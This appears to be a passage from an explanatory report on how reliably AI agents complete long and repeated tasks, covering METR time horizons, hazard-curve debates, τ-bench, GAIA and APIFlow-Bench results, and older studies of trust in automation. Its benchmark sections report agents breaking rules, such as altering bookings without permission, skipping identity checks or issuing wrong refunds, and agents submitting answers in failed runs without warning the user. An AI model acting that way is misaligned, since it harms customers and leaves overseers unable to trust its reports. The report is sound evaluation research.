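The study can't be used to estimate r, because it includes only failed runs and so leaves out any in which an agent noticed its mistake and went on to succeed. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

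### METR's time horizon

Steps are hard to count in real work, since one person's single step is another's ten. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. The evaluation nonprofit paid skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and took the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

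S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. METR calls h the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts 80% success.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. It also doesn't apply to a collection of separate jobs. METR counts 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, and 20 unrelated emails are likewise not a 20-step workflow.

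GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 50% estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours by March 2026. The most advanced model measured in early 2026 had an 80% horizon of only about 1 hour 10 minutes.

The 12-hour estimate had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks were long enough to challenge the model. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that an update in November added much longer tasks, and that models were still improving exponentially on some capabilities but remained weaker at judgment than at coding. The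 update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that measurement is also becoming more difficult.

The rate of growth is better established than any single horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. ErnestScribbler recalculated the figures in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

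Horizons from these tasks may also overstate what a model can do in ordinary work, where goals are less clear and software can't always check the result. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from a general capability index with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

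A model with a 50% horizon can have very different success rates on individual tasks of that length. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

A model usually has to succeed far more than 50% or 80% of the time to replace a fixed action. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Estimating it requires extrapolating from the tasks METR did test, and the result depends on the shape of the curve used.

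### The half-life and its challengers

The simplest shape comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Ord proposed that each agent has a constant *hazard rate*, the chance of failing at the next moment given no failure so far. Success then halves with every additional stretch of length T:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

This is the independent-step rule with minutes of human work in place of steps. T is the agent's half-life, or 50% horizon, which is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

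For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. The measured value was 15 minutes, within the margin of error. Ord took this fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents recovered poorly from earlier mistakes.

The second inference is weaker than the first. In the three-state model, a 50% repair rate still produces a nearly constant hazard after the first few steps, at 0.16% per step instead of 1%. An agent that repairs most of its errors can therefore still have a half-life, though a longer one.

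People didn't fit the constant-hazard pattern. Their success rate was about 50% at 1.5 hours, so with a constant hazard it would have fallen to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks. Alternatively, the data might mix people of different abilities, which would produce the same slow decline even if each person had a constant hazard. Ord added in a footnote that a mix of easy and hard tasks could also slow the decline in AI agents' results.

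In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant hazard. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = exp(−(t/a)ᵏ)

The parameter a sets the time scale, and the shape parameter k (unrelated to the k in pass^k) sets how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard is constant when k is 1, falls when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, while the estimate for people was about 0.37.

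With a falling hazard, a model succeeds more often than the half-life predicts on tasks longer than its 50% horizon, and less often on shorter ones. GPT-5's figures below show how much the choice of curve matters. Each row uses its 50% horizon of 137 minutes, and the logistic curve also passes through its 80% horizon of 25 minutes.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 44 minutes | 2 minutes |
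| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 21 minutes | 7 seconds |
| Logistic | 25 minutes | 29 seconds |

The measured 25 minutes is much closer to the Weibull prediction than to the constant-hazard one. But this measurement isn't enough to determine the 99% horizon, where the estimates differ by a factor of 17. In Hamilton's own fits, the Weibull and logistic curves matched the data about equally well, yet the Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon was a twentieth of the logistic one. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

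Typical interface commands take a person a few seconds, so this uncertainty affects the range that matters for replacing them. Human time may also be a poor guide to difficulty for short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, though difficulty rose steadily for tasks longer than that. A designer who wants to know whether a model can file an email 99% of the time will learn more from a few hundred test requests than from any of these curves.

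### Why the curve can't show what happens within a task

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a falling curve can't reveal anything about how an agent's risk changes while it works, contrary to the assumption behind the dispute so far. The easy and hard tasks described earlier show why. The failure rate among surviving runs fell from 5% to 1.1% over 20 steps, even though each task's own rate never changed.

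Zhao showed that the same can be true of the horizon curve. If β is 1 or less, a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard can reproduce the logistic curve exactly. More generally, if the hazard within every task follows a Weibull curve with the same shape k, and tasks differ only in overall difficulty, any k of at least β can produce the same horizon curve. With β at 0.8, for example, the hazard within tasks could fall (k = 0.8), stay constant (k = 1) or rise (k = 2). Mixing tasks can make a hazard seem to fall faster than it does, but never more slowly, so the curve sets a minimum for k but no maximum.

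Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard and differed only in difficulty. A Weibull fit to the results gave a shape parameter of 0.53, which someone following Hamilton's analysis would have interpreted as a steeply falling hazard.

Comparing the two horizons is a quick way to apply the proof, because β is at most 1 whenever the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. GPT-5's 80% horizon is less than a fifth of its 50% horizon, so the two are compatible with all three possibilities. The curve can still predict how often an agent will succeed on a new task of a given length if the task is similar to METR's, but a supervisor can't use it to tell whether an agent that has worked without error for an hour has become any safer to leave alone.

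Running each task more than once helps show whether the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, a model is as likely to complete a one-hour task correctly twice as a two-hour task once, so pass^2 at one hour equals the single-run success rate at two hours. A higher pass^2 means the hazard rises during tasks, and a lower one means it falls. Zhao applied this test to METR's repeated runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard. The main results pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models in the older of two data sets.

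The results were less stable in the newer data. The main analysis suggested a rising hazard for nine of ten leading models, but the finding held for none of them when Zhao used only tasks with measured, rather than estimated, human times.

Even a stable result would also depend on the assumption that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. METR's data can't show whether this is true, because each task has only one length.

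### The same steps inside a longer task

Zhao tested the assumption in four experiments, each with its hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. The task was a chain of small calculations. The prompt gave a starting digit and two lists of numbers, a and b, and the model had to work out each value from the one before:

xₖ = aₖ × xₖ₋₁ + bₖ

Each experiment used 100 new chains. The model attempted every chain eight times at a short length and eight times at double that length. The first half of the long version was identical to the short version. If a step is equally hard wherever it appears, accuracy on these shared steps should be the same in both.

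| Experiment | Model | Number of steps | Drop in accuracy on the shared steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points |
| Replication | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points at temperature 1, 12.8 at recommended settings |
| Decomposition | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points |

Accuracy fell every time, by more than chance could plausibly explain. In the pilot, 697 of 800 short runs (87%) got all 24 values right. If steps failed independently, the square of that rate, 76%, would be the share of long runs that got all 48 right. Only 72% of the long runs got even the first 24 right.

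At its recommended settings, Qwen3-8B had practically the same accuracy on the first six steps of the 24-step and 48-step tasks. But on steps 19 to 24, runs that had been correct until then failed 1.8% of the time in the 24-step task and 13.4% of the time in the 48-step task.

Doubling the task makes the lists in the prompt longer and requires the model to produce more values. The third experiment separated these two effects. In one condition, the model received lists of 48 entries with an added sentence asking for only the first 24 values. In another, it received lists of 24 entries with the same sentence. Longer lists alone lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, more than the total drop of 9.5. Asking for more values lowered it by another 1.3 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The added sentence seemed to improve accuracy by 3.3 points, which accounts for the difference.

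On gpt-oss-20b, longer lists caused 16.9 points of the 31.5-point drop, or about 54%, and asking for more values caused another 11.4. Part of the drop may reflect the 69 of the 800 longest runs that gave no usable answer, which Zhao counted as failures. Counting all 69 as correct on the shared steps would still leave a drop of at least 22.8 points.

For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists added only 144 tokens to the prompt, far less than studies of long inputs usually use. The model also wrote 1.42 times as much with the longer lists, so the experiment can't show whether it had trouble finding the right entry or lost track during a longer calculation. Errors carried from one step to the next can't fully explain the drop in accuracy. When Zhao wrote out the inputs to each calculation, so that no step needed an earlier result, doubling the number of calculations still lowered accuracy on the first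 24 by 3.6 points.

In the pilot's 48-step chains, the risk of failure at each step rose as the work went on, although the falling horizon curve seemed to suggest that it fell. If the second half had been no harder than the first, the share of runs that finished all 48 steps correctly would have been about 50 percentage points higher.

The experiments show that a designer can't safely assume a step's failure rate in a short task will hold in a long one. They don't measure how much accuracy an office agent would lose in a longer workflow, because both models are small compared with the leading ones and arithmetic on lists is very different from booking travel or updating customer records.

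Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the chain as a new 24-step task, starting from the correct intermediate value. Failure rates fell back to about the level of a short task. Splitting a long workflow into separate requests might also help, but only if something checks the result of each part before the next begins. Otherwise the next part may start from a wrong value and carry the error through to the end.

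## Repeated-run and long-workflow tests of AI agents

Repeated tests on tasks closer to office work than long chains of small sums give a better idea of what happens when a model takes over a command. In τ-bench (2024), one of the first such tests, a language model plays a customer, and the agent has to change a booking or refund an order in a simulated company's database. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites its result for GPT-4o, which succeeded at 61% of retail tasks in a single run but at only 25% in all of eight runs. If GPT-4o had been equally likely to succeed at every task, the second figure would have been about 2%, so it was already dependable on some tasks, but on far fewer than 61%.

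### The same task five times

Rabanser and colleagues, of Princeton University, tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The other benchmark was the airline section of τ-bench, from which they used only 26 of the original 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest, such as wrong answer keys. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the developer allowed it.

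To measure how well the five runs agreed, the researchers used a score called outcome consistency. If p̂ is the share of runs that succeed on one task, and T is the number of tasks, then

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p̂ − 1)²

Suppose a customer is entitled to a refund, and the agent approves it in three runs and refuses it in two. Then p̂ is 0.6 and the task scores (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04. With five runs, only three scores are possible:

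| Successes in five runs | Score for the task |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, the GAIA page of its Holistic Agent Leaderboard, lists scores between 0.58 and 0.84 for outcome consistency, which measures how consistently an agent succeeds or fails when it repeats a task. The agent scoring 0.84 had a mix of successes and failures across five runs on between 17% of tasks, if the runs all split three to two, and 25%, if they all split four to one. At 0.58, the share of tasks with mixed results was between 44% and 66%. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scored only 0.60.

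An agent can get a high consistency score by failing every time. The least accurate model on GAIA answered 12.9% of questions correctly and had a consistency of 0.84, the same as the most accurate model, which answered 79.2% correctly. A model that goes from never completing a task to completing it four times in five loses 0.64 points on that task, though its users are better off. Using only five runs also inflates the score of an erratic agent. One that succeeds at every task half the time should score 0, but with five runs it will average 0.2, because on some tasks four or all five runs will have the same result by chance.

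The leaderboard also has a page for each model's τ-bench results. Princeton HAL's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* give these figures:

| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | March 2024 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
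| Share of accuracy kept after rewording | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Cases with no rule violation | 36% | 95% | 94% |

Accuracy rose by 19 points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, while consistency rose by 0.03. With 26 tasks, a single task going from a three-to-two split to five successes would raise consistency by about that much. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in ability brought only small gains in reliability, with moderate progress on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Part of the difference between the gains in ability and reliability comes from how the consistency score treats steady failure. Still, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on roughly a fifth of a small set of airline requests, which is a high rate for a replacement for a button.

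Across runs, the agents tended to use the same kinds of action but in a different order. This may not matter to a customer, but an auditor checking the agent's work can't rely on a standard sequence. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a problem.

### Reworded requests and broken tools

Unlike a button, a model-driven command has to work for people who phrase the same request differently. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five versions of each request, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. On GAIA, the models' accuracy on the new versions was between 66% and 100% of their accuracy on the originals. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy. The researchers suggest that an agent working with an airline's database has few ways to act on a misreading, whereas on the open web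 a slightly different reading can lead it to run a different search.

The ratio may understate the problem. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to complete and complete ten it used to fail, the ratio is still 100%, even though the result changed on twenty tasks. Some rewordings also made the task easier. One original question asked for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The reworded version asked for the population of Paris, so the model no longer had to identify the country and its capital.

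Models seemed to handle technical faults much better. The researchers made 20% of tool calls fail, with timeouts, server errors and similar problems, and most models kept nearly all their accuracy. But the test was milder than that figure suggests, because in the published pseudocode the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. That leaves 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, of the faults, so the agent receives an error on about 2% of its calls. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that an agent could work through a real outage.

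### Confidence and broken rules

Sending hard cases back to the old form works only if the agent's confidence can be used to identify them. In the ratings that Rabanser and colleagues collected, calibration (the match between average confidence and the actual success rate) was generally strongest in Anthropic's Claude models. But an agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds at 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures.

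A separate measure is how often a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 50%. On τ-bench, the figure was 41% for Claude 3 Haiku, 57% for GPT-5.2 and 72% for GPT-5.5. Setting aside each agent's least confident cases generally improved accuracy on the rest no more than setting aside cases at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On this evidence, a designer in mid-2026 could not rely on an agent's own confidence to decide which refunds a person should check.

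The researchers also looked for broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission, skipping an identity check, or refunding the wrong amount. GPT-5.5 broke at least one rule in about 6% of cases, compared with 64% for Claude 3 Haiku. Wrong refunds and charges were the most common violation for every model. GPT-5.5's violations were only slightly less severe on average, scoring 0.6 compared with 0.7 for Claude 3 Haiku, on a scale where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a severe one as 1. GPT-4o made these judgments, and the researchers had not yet validated them against human judgments.

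### What an average conceals

Rabanser and colleagues object to judging agents by average accuracy alone. An average doesn't show whether failures are limited to a few known tasks or could occur on any of them. Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-27B differed in this way on the business tasks described earlier. An average also gives a misnamed folder the same weight as a permanently deleted one. In comments on a draft evaluation guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Princeton researchers also called accuracy "necessary but insufficient as an evaluation objective".

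An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept that accuracy guarantees reliability only in this case, which agents are far from reaching on realistic tests. Even below perfect accuracy, though, an agent with accuracy a can't have an outcome consistency lower than (2a − 1)², which is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. A consistency score therefore adds a lot of information about an agent that succeeds 60% of the time and very little about a command that works 99% of the time. Neither accuracy nor consistency measures how serious the failures are in the remaining 1% of cases.

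### Chains of up to twenty subtasks

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether success on single tasks carries over to long workflows. Most business agents act through APIs, the interfaces that programs use to send requests to one another. The researchers generated 13 imaginary business systems, each with a series of subtasks that build on the results of earlier ones. Agents attempted the subtasks individually and in chains of up to 20.

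A typical task begins with a complaint that a nightly download has failed. The access token has expired, and the error message shows where to get a new one. The agent has to renew the token and fetch the latest reading, but an outdated address gives different numbers and a summary page gives a rounded value. The agent passes only if it gets the right value from the right source and reports it correctly on a form.

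Nineteen models attempted 467 tasks five times each in July 2026. They succeeded at 92.9% of single subtasks and 74.4% of 20-subtask chains. These figures exclude some chains that no model passed.

If subtasks failed independently, 41.4% of the 20-subtask chains should have succeeded. The researchers calculated this figure separately for each model and world before averaging. Raising 92.9% to the twentieth power would give 23%, which is lower partly because it applies one success rate to every model and world. For two-subtask chains, the predicted and actual success rates were nearly identical, at 84.4% and 84.3%. The gap grew to 33 points at 20 subtasks.

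Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. First, an agent that completes the early subtasks in a world tends to complete the later ones too, so failures cluster in some chains while others have none. Second, a single subtask gets its own full check, but a chain's grade depends on the last subtask and the earlier results that later steps need, so an agent can skip or fail an inessential subtask in the middle and still pass.

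The grading could account for much of the gap. Successful runs of the 20-subtask chains used a median of 14 calls, fewer than one per subtask, so the agents can't have done all 20 subtasks separately. If errors were independent and only about seven of the 20 subtasks affected the grade, the success rate would be the observed 74.4%. Real workflows may also contain unnecessary steps, but this test doesn't show that 20 necessary actions will all succeed three times in four.

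### One success in five, or five in five

The repeated runs separated the models more clearly than the chains did. Each model completed between 85.4% and 92.3% of the 467 tasks at least once in five runs, a range of 7 points. Each completed between 42.2% and 86.1% of the tasks all five times, a range of 44 points. Chance alone would produce a five-out-of-five range of about 7 points, or somewhat more because tasks from the same world resemble each other.

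| Measure over all 467 tasks | Lowest model | Highest model | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one success in five | 85.4% | 92.3% | 7 points |
| All five succeed | 42.2% | 86.1% | 44 points |

GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 68.5% of single runs, but it succeeded in every run on only 42.2% of tasks. The leading models' scores dropped by just 2 to 4 points when every run had to succeed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap model that anyone can download, completed the most tasks at least once, but its drop was only average.

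Most interface commands work on the first attempt, so the second row is the relevant one. In that row, the cheapest models did much worse than their best attempts would suggest.

### Correct work with a wrong report

Agents failed 219 of the 855 runs on the 20-subtask chains that remained. In 169 of these, every check on the system's data passed, and the only fault was in the final answer, such as a wrong value, a missing field or no completed form. So the agents left the system in the right state in 94% of runs, although the official score is 74.4%.

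Which number applies depends on what the user wanted. A badly filled report is a nuisance to someone who needed a meeting room booked, but it fails someone who asked for a reading, even if the database is correct. A wrong report can also cause new errors if the user thinks the work failed and orders it again. But 167 of the 169 cases came from two worlds, so the test is a poor guide to how common the problem is elsewhere.

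The agents could ask for clarification or report that they were stuck, but in 212 of the 219 failed runs they submitted an answer anyway. A user who didn't check the answer would have had no warning that the run had failed.

### How far to trust the chain results

Only eleven worlds reached the full length of 20 subtasks, and all attempts on the same chain share its quirks. GPT-5.5 had the highest success rate on these worlds, at 72.7%, but its 90% confidence interval (45.5% to 90.9%) overlaps with every other model's. The ranking of models on long chains is therefore close to meaningless, whereas the 44-point range in five-run reliability is based on the full set of tasks.

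The researchers report results with and without 18 of the 226 chains, which no model passed in any of 95 attempts. For each of these chains, the grader checked steps that the short instruction didn't mention, though a reference solution could pass. Excluding faulty chains is reasonable, but excluding chains because no model passed them can only raise the average. With the two excluded worlds restored, success on 20-subtask chains falls from 74.4% to 60.9%. That is still above the predicted 41.4%, although the prediction covers only the other nine worlds. People also forget to mention requirements, so some of the excluded failures may resemble ordinary use.

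All the authors work for Postman, which sells software for building and testing APIs and so benefits from interest in the subject. They published the answer keys and 44,362 transcripts, so others can check the grading. Models from one family generated all the worlds and confirmed that the subtasks were solvable. This could have given an advantage to the models from that family in the ranking, though the highest-scoring model came from a different developer.

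### A study that reports faster decline

Khanal and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that success in long workflows falls faster than the multiplication rule predicts. They tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with three runs each and two kinds of agent software. They classified the tasks by how long a person would need as short (up to 5 minutes), medium (5 to 30 minutes), long (30 minutes to 2 hours) or very long (more than 2 hours).

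Their main example is Qwen3 30B, which succeeded at 75.8% of short tasks. They assumed that a long task has about four times as many steps as a short one, so the rule predicts a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33.0%, on long tasks. The actual rate was 22.2%.

The paper's own averages don't support the general claim. The table applies the same rule in two ways, once to the average of all ten models and once to each model separately before averaging the results. The second method is fairer because the models differ so much.

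| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success of the ten models | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% |
| Rule applied to the average | | 58.2% | 33.9% |
| Rule applied to each model, then averaged | | 62.1% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, actual | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3 30B, rule | | 57.5% | 33.0% |

On medium tasks, six of the ten models did worse than the rule predicts, one of them by a fraction of a point. On long tasks, eight of the ten did better; the exceptions were Qwen3 30B and GLM-4.5 Air. Mistral Nemo, the paper's other example, did worse than predicted on medium tasks (12.1% instead of 28.6%) but better on long ones (12.1% instead of 8.2%). On very long tasks the average rose slightly, to 52.1%, which no version of the rule would predict.

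The result also depends on the assumed number of steps. Long tasks take people at least six times as long as short ones. If they also have six times the steps, rather than four, the prediction for Qwen3 30B drops to 19%, below its actual 22.2%. But human time doesn't reliably indicate the number of steps, since some documents that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight calls from an agent. Without a count of the steps that had to succeed, the data can't show whether the decline was faster or slower than the rule predicts.

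Both papers use correlated errors to explain their results, but the results are opposite. Suppose two steps each fail 10% of the time. Both succeed in 81% of runs if the failures are independent, and in 90% if the failures always occur in the same runs. This kind of correlation makes long workflows succeed more often than the rule predicts, as Wan and colleagues argue. Khanal and colleagues reason that a confused agent tends to stay confused, but under the rule a run is already lost after its first error, so further errors can't lower the result. Success falls below the rule's prediction only if later steps become harder for an agent that has made no mistakes so far, as in Zhao's number chains.

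The two tests also differ in ways that could produce opposite results even if the agents behaved alike. In APIFlow-Bench, the short and long versions come from the same world, and the grader ignores some intermediate steps. Khanal and colleagues compared short tasks with different long ones, so the long tasks may contain harder steps. They also stopped agents that used too many steps or too much text, which is more likely on long tasks. Their models were open models available in early 2026, and several were much weaker than those Wan and colleagues tested.

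In their data, the effect of task length depended on the kind of work. In software engineering, the average score, which gives partial credit for finished subtasks, fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A short test could also mislead someone choosing between models. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B had similar success rates on short tasks, at 74.7% and 75.8%, but on very long ones Llama succeeded 54.5% of the time and Qwen 34.3%.

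### Models that continue their own mistakes

An agent can fail at a long task because it chose a bad plan or carried out a good one badly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested execution alone by supplying the plan. The model was given a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn it was given one of the words and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

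All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but accuracy on individual turns declined as the conversation went on. Within 15 turns, even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having gotten every total right. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. With no planted errors, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made. This is probably because language models learn to predict likely continuations of a text,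 and a text full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reason in writing before they answer did not. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 maintained stable accuracy even when every earlier total was wrong, and didn't refer back to those totals in their reasoning. Removing the earlier turns from the conversation helped models without this ability, but asking them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

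These results are for models from 2025, and leading agents now generally reason before acting, so this weakness is probably less common now. It can't explain every decline over long tasks, because Zhao's models made more errors in longer chains even when they had no earlier mistakes to copy. Managing the history can also make performance worse. When Khanal and colleagues gave agents a notepad that stayed in view throughout the task, scores on long tasks fell for six of ten models and improved for none.

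Sinha and colleagues also asked models to process many words in one turn and measured the most they could add with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 could add 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, even large models could add no more than six. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 9,750 additions. However, a model can group these numbers and add them in any order, which isn't possible when each action depends on the last. A spreadsheet formula adds all 2,176 without a mistake, so GPT-5's result gives no reason to replace the formula.

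### Newer models

Published repeated-run tests are months behind the newest models. The Princeton figures end with a model from May 2026, and the APIFlow-Bench figures date from July. Shopot's *τ²-Bench Airline leaderboard*, an undated third-party page for τ-bench's successor, includes later models. It lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 79.2% (standard deviation 1.3 points), Claude Opus 5 at 78.8% (2.1 points), and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 78.7% (2.5 points).

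Those deviations describe the average score, which can stay almost the same while individual tasks succeed in one run and fail in the next, so they do not show what share of tasks a model completes every time. The leading scores are also within about one point of each other, perhaps more because some tasks are faulty or impossible than because the models share a limit. In the Princeton study, accuracy rose considerably after the researchers removed the faulty airline tasks.

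### Real users, lasting effects and rare disasters

The customer in τ-bench is a language model following a script, and APIFlow-Bench has no user beyond the first request. Real customers misremember booking numbers, change their minds halfway through and get annoyed, which could make an agent less reliable in use than in the benchmarks. But people also learn which phrases work and stop using a command for things it does badly, so failures could become less frequent with practice. Neither benchmark can show which effect is larger.

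Benchmarks also undo the effects of each run before the next begins. Khanal and colleagues, for example, gave the agent a fresh copy of its files every time. This is necessary for a fair comparison, but it means that a duplicate record or a half-finished booking can't affect the next request. In a real office, an agent that handles the same refund five times may pay it five times, and each run starts with whatever changes earlier runs left behind.

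Rare, severe failures are the hardest to find this way. Twenty-six tasks with five runs each make 130 runs per model, which would have only a 12% chance of including a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs. APIFlow-Bench, with about 2,335 runs per model, would have a 90% chance of catching the same failure but only a 21% chance of catching one that happens once in 10,000 runs. These figures assume that the tasks give the agent an opportunity to do the damage, such as access to customer records that it could delete.

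## Laboratory experiments on trust in imperfect automation

Whether people do better with an agent than without it depends partly on how they respond to its errors, which tests of the agent working alone can't show. Checking more of its results catches more errors but uses up more of the time they hoped to save. Psychologists studied these responses long before language models existed, mostly with warning systems for pilots, air traffic controllers and baggage screeners.

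### The usual experiment

Suppose researchers ask students to look for knives in X-ray images of luggage. One group works without an aid. Another group has an aid that marks suspicious bags, and the researchers have set it to be wrong about one bag in five. If the second group sorts the bags more accurately, an aid that is 80% reliable is worth having for this task.

The aid can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways:

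| | The aid gives an alert | The aid is silent |
|---|---|---|
| The bag contains a knife | Hit | Miss |
| The bag contains no knife | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Its reliability is the share of all cases it gets right:

reliability = (hits + correct rejections) / all cases

Many experiments add a second task, such as keeping a cursor on a target with a joystick, because pilots and controllers rarely do one thing at a time. An aid can then improve performance on one task while worsening it on the other.

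### The 70% crossover

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon published a synthesis of such experiments, based on 35 comparisons of people with and without an aid. They scored a comparison 1 if the aided people did significantly better, −1 if they did significantly worse and 0 if there was no clear difference, with a few scores of 2 or −2. A straight line fitted to the scores rose with the aid's reliability and crossed zero at 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.77), so an aid that was less than about 70% reliable was more likely to hurt performance than help it.

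Citations of the synthesis give different numbers of studies. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, went through it study by study for the FAA and counted 16. Their count is slightly uncertain, because the nine studies they kept for their own analysis and the eight they list as dropped add up to 17. The difference doesn't affect the crossover, which comes from the 35 comparisons. Many studies supplied several comparisons because they tested more than one level of reliability or measured more than one result.

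The FAA wanted to know whether a program that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough for controllers' main radar screens. Rein and colleagues added three studies to the nine, for a total of 12 studies and 34 comparisons. Instead of scoring each result as better or worse, they measured the size of the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of the individual results. A d of 0.8 counts as large. The fitted line was

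d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

This crosses zero at a reliability of 0.65, close to the earlier figure of 0.70. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.39 to 0.72, so the data can't show whether a typical aid with a reliability of 0.60 helps or hurts.

Reliability explained only 24% of the variation in effects, and the task seems to matter at least as much. In one artificial visual search, an aid with 67% reliability produced a very large improvement (d ≈ 3). In simulated drone flights, an aid with 80% reliability produced small negative effects of −0.33 and −0.02. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm. Both came from the same research group and used similar flight tasks, and without them there would be no crossover to calculate.

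Another weakness of the percentage is that it depends on how researchers count correct non-alerts. The FAA program's reliability was above the crossover when they counted every pair of aircraft it correctly left alone, and below it when they counted none. If 10 of 1,000 pairs are on course for a conflict, a program that never gives an alert is 99% reliable by the first method but useless, because it misses all 10. A model that acts on its own initiative can likewise score high by doing nothing most of the time.

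### Why 70% is no threshold for actions

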